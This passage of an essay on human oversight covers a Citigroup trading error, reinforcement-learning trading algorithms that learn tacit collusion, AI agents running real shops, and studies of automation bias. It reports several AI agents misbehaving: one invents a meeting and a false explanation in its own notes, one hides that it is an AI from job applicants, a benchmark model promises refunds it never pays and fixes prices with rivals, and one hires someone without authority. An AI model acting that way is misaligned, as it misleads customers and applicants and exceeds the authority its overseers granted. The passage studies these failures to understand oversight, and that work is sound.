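The regulation requires the trader in charge of an algorithm to monitor it in real time while the firm is sending orders. A risk function that is independent of the trader and able to challenge them must do the same, though a third party may fill this role. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. A desk with nobody watching would therefore break the rule, however good its software was.

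### A trader in the loop at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset some of the risk from a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

The order system showed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that traders were allowed to override. A second window showed a total of about $196 billion, the amount left after the system had blocked the largest orders, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm.

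Carelessness was only part of the explanation. According to the FCA, the trader had checked the size of the order in a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the price. The price feed was down, so the software had substituted a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million, so the figure falsely suggested that the order was correct.

Other automatic controls suspended most of the remaining orders, and the algorithm was designed to sell gradually over the day. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended. Several European share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

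The monitoring teams did not catch the error. The team that watched the desk's orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trader placed the order. That desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none of them. Its staff called other desks and checked newswires to find out why the market was falling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority reports that the risk team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The risk team emailed about the incident 20 minutes after it ended.

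The trader found the error at 09:07 when checking the desk's overall exposure. The trader expected a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if prices rose, but the screen showed an $800 million position that would gain if prices fell, and it was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

Selling had begun at 08:56:40 and lasted just under 14 minutes, at an average cost of about $3.5 million a minute. Citigroup took more than ten of those minutes to detect the problem and three and a half to decide what to do and stop the selling. Knight's staff, by contrast, saw their problem early but took far too long to halt the system. A cancel button that worked the first time might still have saved Citigroup several million dollars.

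The trader typed a number into the wrong field and then approved the mistake. Software that passed the client's trade directly to the hedging system would have avoided that error. But the trader was also the only person who noticed that the position was wrong, because they knew what it should have been. Software can make the same comparison if someone builds it. One of the SEC's criticisms of Knight was that it had no control comparing the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it.

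Citigroup could also have prevented the error with a simple limit. Its New York desk had been able to block any basket above a set total value since 2013, but its London desk did not have this control. Another limit suspended orders in a share once its price had moved too far. The bank had raised that limit from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. They addressed their notices to the firm, although Britain also has a regime that holds named senior managers responsible.

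### When the harm looks like profit

Limits on losses, order sizes and message rates catch systems that behave abnormally, but would miss trading algorithms that had learned to make steady profits at other investors' expense.

Suppose two firms both know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and that every 1,000 shares they buy between them raise the price by $1. If each buys the amount that is best for itself given what the other buys, each buys 4,000 shares. The price rises by $8 and each firm makes $16,000. If they buy only 3,000 each, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18,000. Sellers then receive less, and the price is further from what the share is worth.

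Firms normally find it hard to keep holding back. A firm that bought 4,500 shares while its rival kept to 3,000 would make $20,250, and the rival would make $13,500, so firms that want to hold back usually need an agreement, or at least a threat.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning algorithms would restrain themselves without either. They simulated a market in which a few well-informed traders trade repeatedly alongside others who buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price from the total flow of orders. They replaced the informed traders with algorithms that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error.

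Each algorithm keeps a table of estimates of how profitable each size of trade is in each situation. After a trade, it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on new experience and ρ is the weight on future profit. At first the algorithm often picks trades at random, to explore. Later it nearly always picks the trade with the highest estimate. The algorithms' inputs were the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. They could not communicate and had no information about whom they were trading against.

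The algorithms nevertheless learned to hold back, and made profits above the competitive level across a wide range of settings. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened. One occurred when there was little random trading and enough investors ignored short-term news, so the last price revealed whether anyone had traded heavily. The algorithms traded lightly after a moderate price move and heavily after a large one. The heavy trading cut everyone's profits, so it punished any failure to hold back, although nobody had programmed it to.

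In noisier markets, the algorithms traded too cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. For example, an algorithm might value a bold trade at 10 and a cautious one at 8, with a learning rate (α) of 0.1 and no weight on the future. An unlucky result of −40 lowers its estimate for the bold trade to 5. The algorithm then usually makes the cautious trade, so it rarely gets the results that would correct the low estimate. A lucky result of 60 raises the estimate to 15, but the algorithm keeps making the bold trade, and ordinary results bring the estimate back towards 10. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. When all the algorithms become too cautious in this way, they all profit.

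Under both mechanisms, more collusion made it harder to trade without moving the price and left prices less accurate. Collusion grew stronger when there were fewer informed traders.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the paper by Dou and colleagues rules out any agreement, communication or intent. This is a reasonable objection to the word "collusion", and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier definition might exclude the second mechanism. The legal consequences are more troubling. Dou and colleagues point out that antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, so it would largely miss algorithms that have neither, even though investors who sold too cheaply would be harmed either way.

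This may or may not happen in real markets. The simulated algorithms faced the same kind of opponent for as long as they needed to learn, while real desks change their software and meet new rivals. But reinforcement learning is already in use. According to the paper, American regulators had approved a Nasdaq order type based on it.

If such collusion did occur, a firm's own overseers would have little reason to look for it. The firm would be profiting, so its rate of loss in the loss formula would be negative, and the time to detect could be indefinite. People who collude know they are doing it. Currency traders at several large banks coordinated in chat rooms until 2013 and left messages that regulators later published, but an algorithm's table of estimates contains no such evidence. A firm could test its algorithms against copies of themselves before using them, and a regulator could compare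 prices and trading costs across many firms, but someone would first have to suspect a problem even though the firm was making money from it.

### AI agents that trade

Regulators now worry about similar effects among AI agents built on large language models. In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee had examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information.

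*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work, explains that markets can cope with many foolish traders if their mistakes are independent, but that agents running on the same model may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten desks each have a 1% chance of misreading a piece of news. The chance that five or more misread it is about one in 40 million if their errors are independent, but 1% if all ten use the same model and it fails in the same way for each.

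A kill switch at one firm does little when agents at many firms react the same way. It may even make things worse, because if every desk's limits trip at once, all the desks withdraw and nobody is left to buy. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned about agents reacting in unison and said they might need new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞, adds that the Bank is studying the problem with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. The options include market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or halt trading.

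If a switch could halt a whole market, officials would decide when to use it. They would know less about any one system than the firm running it, and their mistakes would halt far more legitimate business. They could reduce the delay by setting the trigger in advance, as exchanges do with circuit breakers that respond to price moves. However, price moves would be a poor trigger for stopping slow collusion.

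Breeden also said that a human must be responsible for the models. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders don't expect to be replaced soon, because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but European law supports them for now, since RTS 6 requires a trader in charge of each algorithm to monitor it while it trades. Its article on monitoring doesn't limit how many algorithms one trader may be in charge of.

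## How judgement is exercised in shops and offices run by AI agents

Limits and kill switches work when a firm can set a threshold in advance. Much of the work in a shop or an office has no such threshold. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a customer's excuse is good enough or whether a colleague who keeps turning up late should lose their job.

Judgement covers three acts. The first is applying a rule to a case its author did not foresee, as the refund clerk did when a customer missed the deadline because she was in hospital. The second is recognising that the goal itself is wrong. If the retailer's director asked for a lower refund rate, and the rate fell because customers were giving up on the claims form, a clerk might point out that the retailer was pursuing the wrong goal. The third is declining to act, for example when a customer asks for an unearned discount or a manager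 gives an improper order.

AI agents have run a few real shops since 2025, and the companies behind the trials have openly reported what went wrong. These companies are Anthropic, which makes the model the shops used, and its partner Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents. Both get attention from funny mistakes, so the mistakes they published are probably not a typical sample.

### Project Vend

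Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office that consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with its customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs acted as wholesaler and restocked the fridge. The agent was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

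The AI agent's shop lost money. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others made similar requests, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its steepest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent passed up the profit and said only that it would keep the request in mind.

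The agent also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. A staff discount makes sense where staff are a small share of customers, but this one cut prices for almost everyone. On an item that cost the shop $8 and sold for $10, it would turn a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss. When an employee pointed out the problem, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

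The agent refused when employees tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances. It was much worse at refusing requests that were merely bad for the shop. Anthropic suspects this was because the model had been trained to be helpful.

The strangest episode began on 31 March, when the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded an imaginary meeting in which the security staff explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. The agent then went back to normal, and Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. An investigator who had only the agent's notes would have found a false explanation.

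Other trials that year had similar results. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. One customer asked an agent to include a trust score and a business score in every message, and the agent then pursued the scores more than profit.

Anthropic published a follow-up in December, also called *Project Vend* (2025). The shop now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, one of the most useful changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the better models, because the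 tools and instructions also changed and employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

Anthropic also appointed an AI manager called Seymour Cash, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager largely missed the purpose of cutting them, because it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the whole price instead of part of it. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, a problem for any team of agents that check one another.

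Some of the remaining errors were legal. An engineer asked the shopkeeper to consider a contract for a large amount of onions in January at a price agreed in advance. The AI manager welcomed the idea and drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would have known about the law either. A spending limit would probably not have caught the problem, because the shop would have owed only $60 if onions had risen to 80 cents.

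A human shopkeeper would probably have avoided these two mistakes by the agent. After a report of shoplifting, it offered an employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Then, during a vote on a name for the AI manager, it accepted an unsupported claim about the result and announced that an employee, Mihir, was the company's actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

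Anthropic also let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the agent. They talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, mostly books, candles, games and prints. It also set the opening hours, interviewed applicants by phone and hired the staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes the arrangement as having no human "decision-makers". The shop still has human operators, because its clerks do the daily work and can see what happens. The trial mainly replaces the manager above them.

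Luna made the kind of mistakes a clerk would spot at once. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on the shop floor. It picked a painter based in Afghanistan for the shopfront. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

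When hiring, Luna sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked, because it thought that telling them would put good candidates off. That may well have been true, but applicants who would be put off might want to know for that reason.

Two doctors from a Boston hospital tried to buy something in June, but Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the clerk to take their money. The doctors spent about two weeks emailing Luna about failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs they had ordered arrived broken. The clerk could see exactly what was wrong but had no authority to fix it, the opposite of the refunds director's position.

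Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. *On Running a Real Business*, a post that Luna generated 13 days after opening, reported growing revenue and a new book club. By September, about $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot. The shop's finances may be even worse than these figures suggest, because Andon Labs is probably paying some of the bills with other money. Two full-time clerks on San Francisco's minimum wage, a little over $19 an hour, would have cost more than $33,000 by then, before any rent or stock.

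The clerks supply some of the judgement that the agent lacks. One of them, Felix Carson, told *IEEE Spectrum* that he sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps asking him to pick up a built-in electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster. He still calls it a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off. Another worker described his supervisor to Pirate Wires (2026) as "a damn near non-entity".

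At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen has no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. The baristas later put Mona's odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

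One of Luna's employees arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal warning, and further lateness to dismissal, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder. The employee was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival must have come by the ninth shift, and probably around the fourth. Yet Luna let the problem continue for months.

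The handbook had dropped out of Luna's working memory. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for months keeps notes in storage and has to look them up. Luna still had the file, but nothing prompted it to check the handbook. Luna gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training, but formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. On one shift when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late.

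Andon Labs staff eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning, then dismissal after a staff member told it the employee had already had warnings, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. Luna advised that a person deliver the news in a conversation. People at Andon Labs, which legally employs the shop's workers, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

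The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs' blog post called this the first time, to the company's knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human. The post also conceded that "we had to remind her to act". But Andon Labs started the review, supplied a decisive fact and ended the employment, so "recommended" describes Luna's part better than "fired".

Applying the attendance rule took memory more than judgement. It was harder to decide what the employee deserved after Luna had left 11 late arrivals unrecorded. That arguably signalled that lateness didn't matter much, and a fair-minded manager might have started again with a clear final warning, as Luna first proposed. Petersson thought the policy had been clear. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the employee also bought snacks on the company card after Luna had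 withdrawn its approval, and on another occasion set off for the store even though Luna had written "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The delay cost the shop sales and left customers outside a locked door. Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed the original interview appointment, an odd choice given that the previous employee had been dismissed for unreliability.

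### Skyfall's three businesses

The startup Skyfall AI has gone further and bought companies for its agents to run. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) describes its July 2026 plan to spend up to $1 million on a small software or e-commerce business and double that business's revenue within six months. By 9 November, Skyfall owned three small digital businesses, all run by a network of agents called Steve, according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026).

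The first business increased its monthly revenue by 127.7% "over the last quarter", but Steve had been in charge for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before the agents did. The second had been shrinking for five years before the sale. Skyfall AI says in its announcement that the business's revenue has stabilised, and Stanciuc adds that it is still 3% below its level at purchase. The third had been running on Steve for only a week. These revenue figures come from the company selling the system, and they don't show whether the businesses make a profit.

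Skyfall advertises businesses that run "100% autonomously", but a human owner still sets the direction and makes the critical decisions. Software sorts each proposed action into one of four levels: run it, run it and notify the owner, ask for approval, or block it. For example, the owner might let Steve pay refunds of up to $30 but require approval for larger ones.

A threshold like this sorts cases by the amount of money involved, and the cases that need judgement are often small. On the retailer's bad Tuesday, a $30 rule would have stopped nothing, because the agents were refusing refunds, which spends no money. Skyfall's software also checks the effect on customers, so an owner could write a rule about refusals, but only if they anticipated the problem.

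Steve did deal with one failure itself. During a website update, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept handing the same task back to each other, and one of them lacked the access to do it. According to Skyfall, Steve changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent now settles such disputes. The company also promised public dashboards of each business's decisions, under anonymous names, so customers will have trouble telling whether the decisions were about them.

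### Who noticed, who decided and who paid

| Failure | Who noticed | Who decided what to do | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff discount for nearly every customer | A customer | The agent, which soon went back on its decision | The shop |
| Illegal onion contract | An employee who knew the law | The AI manager, once told | Nobody |
| Employee announced as chief executive | The project's overseers | The overseers | The overseers, in time |
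| Eggs for a café with no stove | The baristas | The agent, after they objected | The café |
| Purchase that took two weeks | The two customers | Luna, by email | The customers |
| Worker late for 17 of 23 shifts | Andon Labs staff | Andon Labs, on Luna's recommendation | Customers and the shop, then the worker |
| Agents passing a task back and forth | Steve, by Skyfall's account | Steve | Skyfall |

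People noticed every failure in the table except the last, and most of those people dealt directly with the shop. Some were unusually helpful. For example, the customer who questioned the staff discount worked for the company that ran the shop. Most customers would have taken the 25% and said nothing. The table also necessarily omits any failures that nobody noticed.

The agents bore none of the losses. Anthropic and Andon Labs had set the money aside for experiments and could accept losing it in order to learn something, but the dismissed worker and the two doctors could not treat their own losses that way.

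### Weaker models, or a lack of standing

Many of these errors seem to come from temporary limits of weaker models. Project Vend's finances improved within months, and tools or checklists fixed several of its worst habits. Software could show Luna the handbook before every staffing decision and count late arrivals. Accounts differ on whether Luna was using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal, but Anthropic has since released stronger models than either.

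The Next Web disagrees, arguing that across the two shops the agents got better at commerce but not at discernment. That fairly describes 2025, when the shopkeeper had learned to price its stock but was ready to sign the onion contract. However, it is little evidence about the models of late 2026, and the two trials are hard to compare because Project Vend's customers were trying to trick the agent.

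Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, gives a more controlled comparison. According to AI Engineer, each model runs a vending business for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers and coping with disruptions, and its score is the final bank balance. A second version, Vending-Bench Arena, adds competing agents that can trade, cooperate or start price wars. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. Andon Labs also reported that the model had promised customers refunds it didn't pay and, in Arena, had coordinated prices with its rivals.

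The benchmark counts an unpaid refund as success because it leaves more money in the bank. Higher scores are therefore good evidence that agents are getting better at commerce, but weak evidence that they can tell when they have pursued profit too far. A model trained harder on results than the shopkeeper of 2025, which gave too much away, may give too little. Petersson told Inc. that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals".

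The other reading is that some judgements need a person whom those affected recognise as entitled to decide, and who will have to answer for the decision. Dismissal is the clearest case. Even if a better agent had counted the late arrivals correctly, weighed the unenforced rule and reached the right answer by the fifth shift, the worker could still reasonably want to put their side to someone who could change the outcome and would have to defend it to colleagues or a court. An agent can listen and reconsider, but it can't lose its job or its reputation if it treats someone unfairly.

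The confusion over Mihir was also about who had the right to give orders. A more sceptical agent would have asked for proof of the vote, but an agent cannot use good judgement to settle who has that right. Someone outside the system has to have the authority to decide, and the overseers did.

People with the standing to make a decision don't always make it well. Human managers sack people unfairly and tolerate lateness from their friends. A manager who approves whatever the agent recommends contributes only standing, and the SFGate reporter thought people were already rubber-stamping Luna's decisions. Standing also depends partly on custom, and people may come to accept an agent's decision on a refund long before they accept one on a dismissal.

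On the evidence so far, better models and tools will probably fix most of the failures in the table, including the lost handbook. A person will still be needed for decisions like the dismissal, because the worker is owed, among other things, someone who can answer for it. Better models and tools will only partly solve the problem of recognising that a goal has gone wrong. An agent might well spot that fewer discounts had led to more refunds, but a shop's owners have to decide whether it should exist to make money, to test AI or to serve Cow Hollow.

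Andon Labs has promised its workers that, "for now", nobody's livelihood will depend on an AI's judgement alone. It can keep this promise fairly easily because studying Luna's logs is its business. A firm that uses agents to save on managers has less reason to pay people to check the agents' work so closely, and the person who signs a dismissal there may know little about the worker beyond what the agent has written.

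## Why distant human supervisors lose the ability to supervise

Companies usually answer such worries by keeping a human overseer, and the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Oversight works only if the overseer can tell when something has gone wrong, and people who merely watch a system tend to lose that ability.

### The ironies of automation

Engineers met this problem in process plants and cockpits long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

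Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that after years of monitoring, an expert may handle the controls like a novice. Yet the expert takes over only when something is wrong, when the job requires someone more skilled than average. Monitoring also weakens operators' knowledge of the plant, because people readily recall only what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.

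A person called in during an emergency also has no time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a system effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for operators to check the decisions of a computer that the company installed because it made better decisions than they did.

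She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work. This spending could reduce what a company saves on labour by automating.

Some of Bainbridge's argument applies weakly to offices. A refunds director doesn't need the manual skill to adjust a valve, and can halt the unit without risking an explosion. Bainbridge herself recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down. Her argument about knowledge applies much better, because a director who has never settled a claim, or last did so ten years ago, has to judge whether an agent settled one well.

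### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what it means for the task. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with help from an expert system, an early kind of AI. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions themselves. The amount of control people had over the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought this loss most likely came from the shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

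This result comes from a laboratory task and concerns slower decisions, not wrong ones. But slow decisions can be expensive, as they were at Knight Capital. On the retailer's bad Tuesday, a clerk would already know which depots were usually late and what customers had been saying that week. A director who hears of the problem on Friday has to find this out before deciding whether to stop the unit.

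*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation, which other researchers had proposed as a way to keep operators involved. In the refunds unit, for example, agents might collect the evidence and leave the decision to a clerk. This would probably keep the clerk aware of what is happening, but the business would still have to pay much of the wage bill.

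### Deferring to the machine

Overseers who do keep track may still defer to the system. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured it among medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without an AI system's advice. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38, or about 7% of the 560 assessments. Time pressure didn't make such errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

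The 7% probably understates the danger. It is a share of all the assessments, including those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the experts must have accepted wrong advice at a higher rate when it contradicted their correct judgement. They had also formed their own view before seeing the AI's, whereas an overseer usually sees the agent's conclusion before thinking about the case.

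Training may not be enough to keep supervisors from accepting an AI system's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which some doctors received AI advice containing errors and others received error-free advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, although they had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the advice.

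The effort needed to correct an AI also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. If the refunds overseer can approve a decision with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it, the retailer should expect the overseer to approve a lot of decisions, including wrong ones.

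### Skills that fade, and some that don't

The best-known recent evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the video as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it.

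In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study was observational, so differences in patients or season between the two periods, rather than AI, may have caused the decline. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% after giving it up. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had AI but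 showed no significant lasting gain or loss afterwards.

The Norwegian trial also had enough data to make a large effect unlikely. In Poland, the odds of finding a growth fell by 31% after adjustment for other factors. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the results are compatible with a range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different kinds of growth, but the claim that a few months of using AI makes doctors worse now looks doubtful.

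However, the doctors in both studies still handled the camera and looked for growths, with AI looking too, so neither study tested what Bainbridge had in mind. The refunds overseer, by contrast, settles no claims. Skill probably fades faster in people who stop doing the work than in people who do it with help, but the colonoscopy results provide little evidence of how much faster.

### Too many decisions to check

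Even an overseer with perfect skill and attention would run out of time. Fifty reviewers could look at every refund claim, but with little more than a minute for each, they could only confirm that the agent followed the rules. An overseer might need five minutes to read the customer's messages, open the courier's record and consider whether the rule made sense. At that rate, one person could review about 100 cases in an eight-hour day, or 0.5% of the unit's 20,000 daily decisions. Reviewing everything this carefully would take 208 people, twice the number of clerks the agents replaced.

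Suppose one overseer picks 100 cases at random each day and recognises every faulty decision among them.

| Faulty decisions a day | Chance that the day's sample includes one | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 days |
| 10 | 5% | 20 days |
| 100 | 39% | 2.5 days |
| 300 | 78% | 1.3 days |

With 300 wrong refusals a day, the overseer will probably open one on the first day. But the tracking record shows the parcel as delivered, so the refusal looks correct. A random sample of 100 contains only one or two of these refusals on average, too few to show the pattern that a clerk could notice from her calls. Better sampling would make bad cases easier to find, but the overseer might still not recognise them.

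*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing the people who review them. It warns that this can happen unnoticed long before any particular failure gets past them.

### People who already supervise AI agents

Software developers have become the largest group of people who oversee AI agents. Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's model writes and runs programs, long required users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%.

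Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed, which may be a sensible use of their attention. Some may just have been changing a default they never liked.

Having people approve each action was not working well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. But the company also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, in which it replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

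The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may do better with code they care about. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, it made that check the default for many users in place of manual approval, partly because human oversight had performed poorly.

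Other sources support the general finding. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. How users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the users had let the agent act without asking. Some did so to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have called approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

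People scrutinise an agent's work when something visibly breaks, but often miss faults when nothing does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. When the code failed the automated checks, participants readily identified the faults. In two tasks, the code was wrong but passed the checks, which participants knew to be incomplete. They fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

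A visible failure also made people more careful, but possibly not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one faultless task in between. The samples are small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty.

People who knew the programming language better fixed more of the hidden defects, as Bainbridge would have expected. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, with only six beginners, but the pattern suggests that people learn to supervise this work by doing it themselves rather than by supervising it.

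Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." They add that the problem could reinforce itself, because developers often train models on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which are harder to check properly. They present this as a possibility and have not measured it. A company would find the effect hard to notice, since approval rates would go up.

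### When oversight exists on paper

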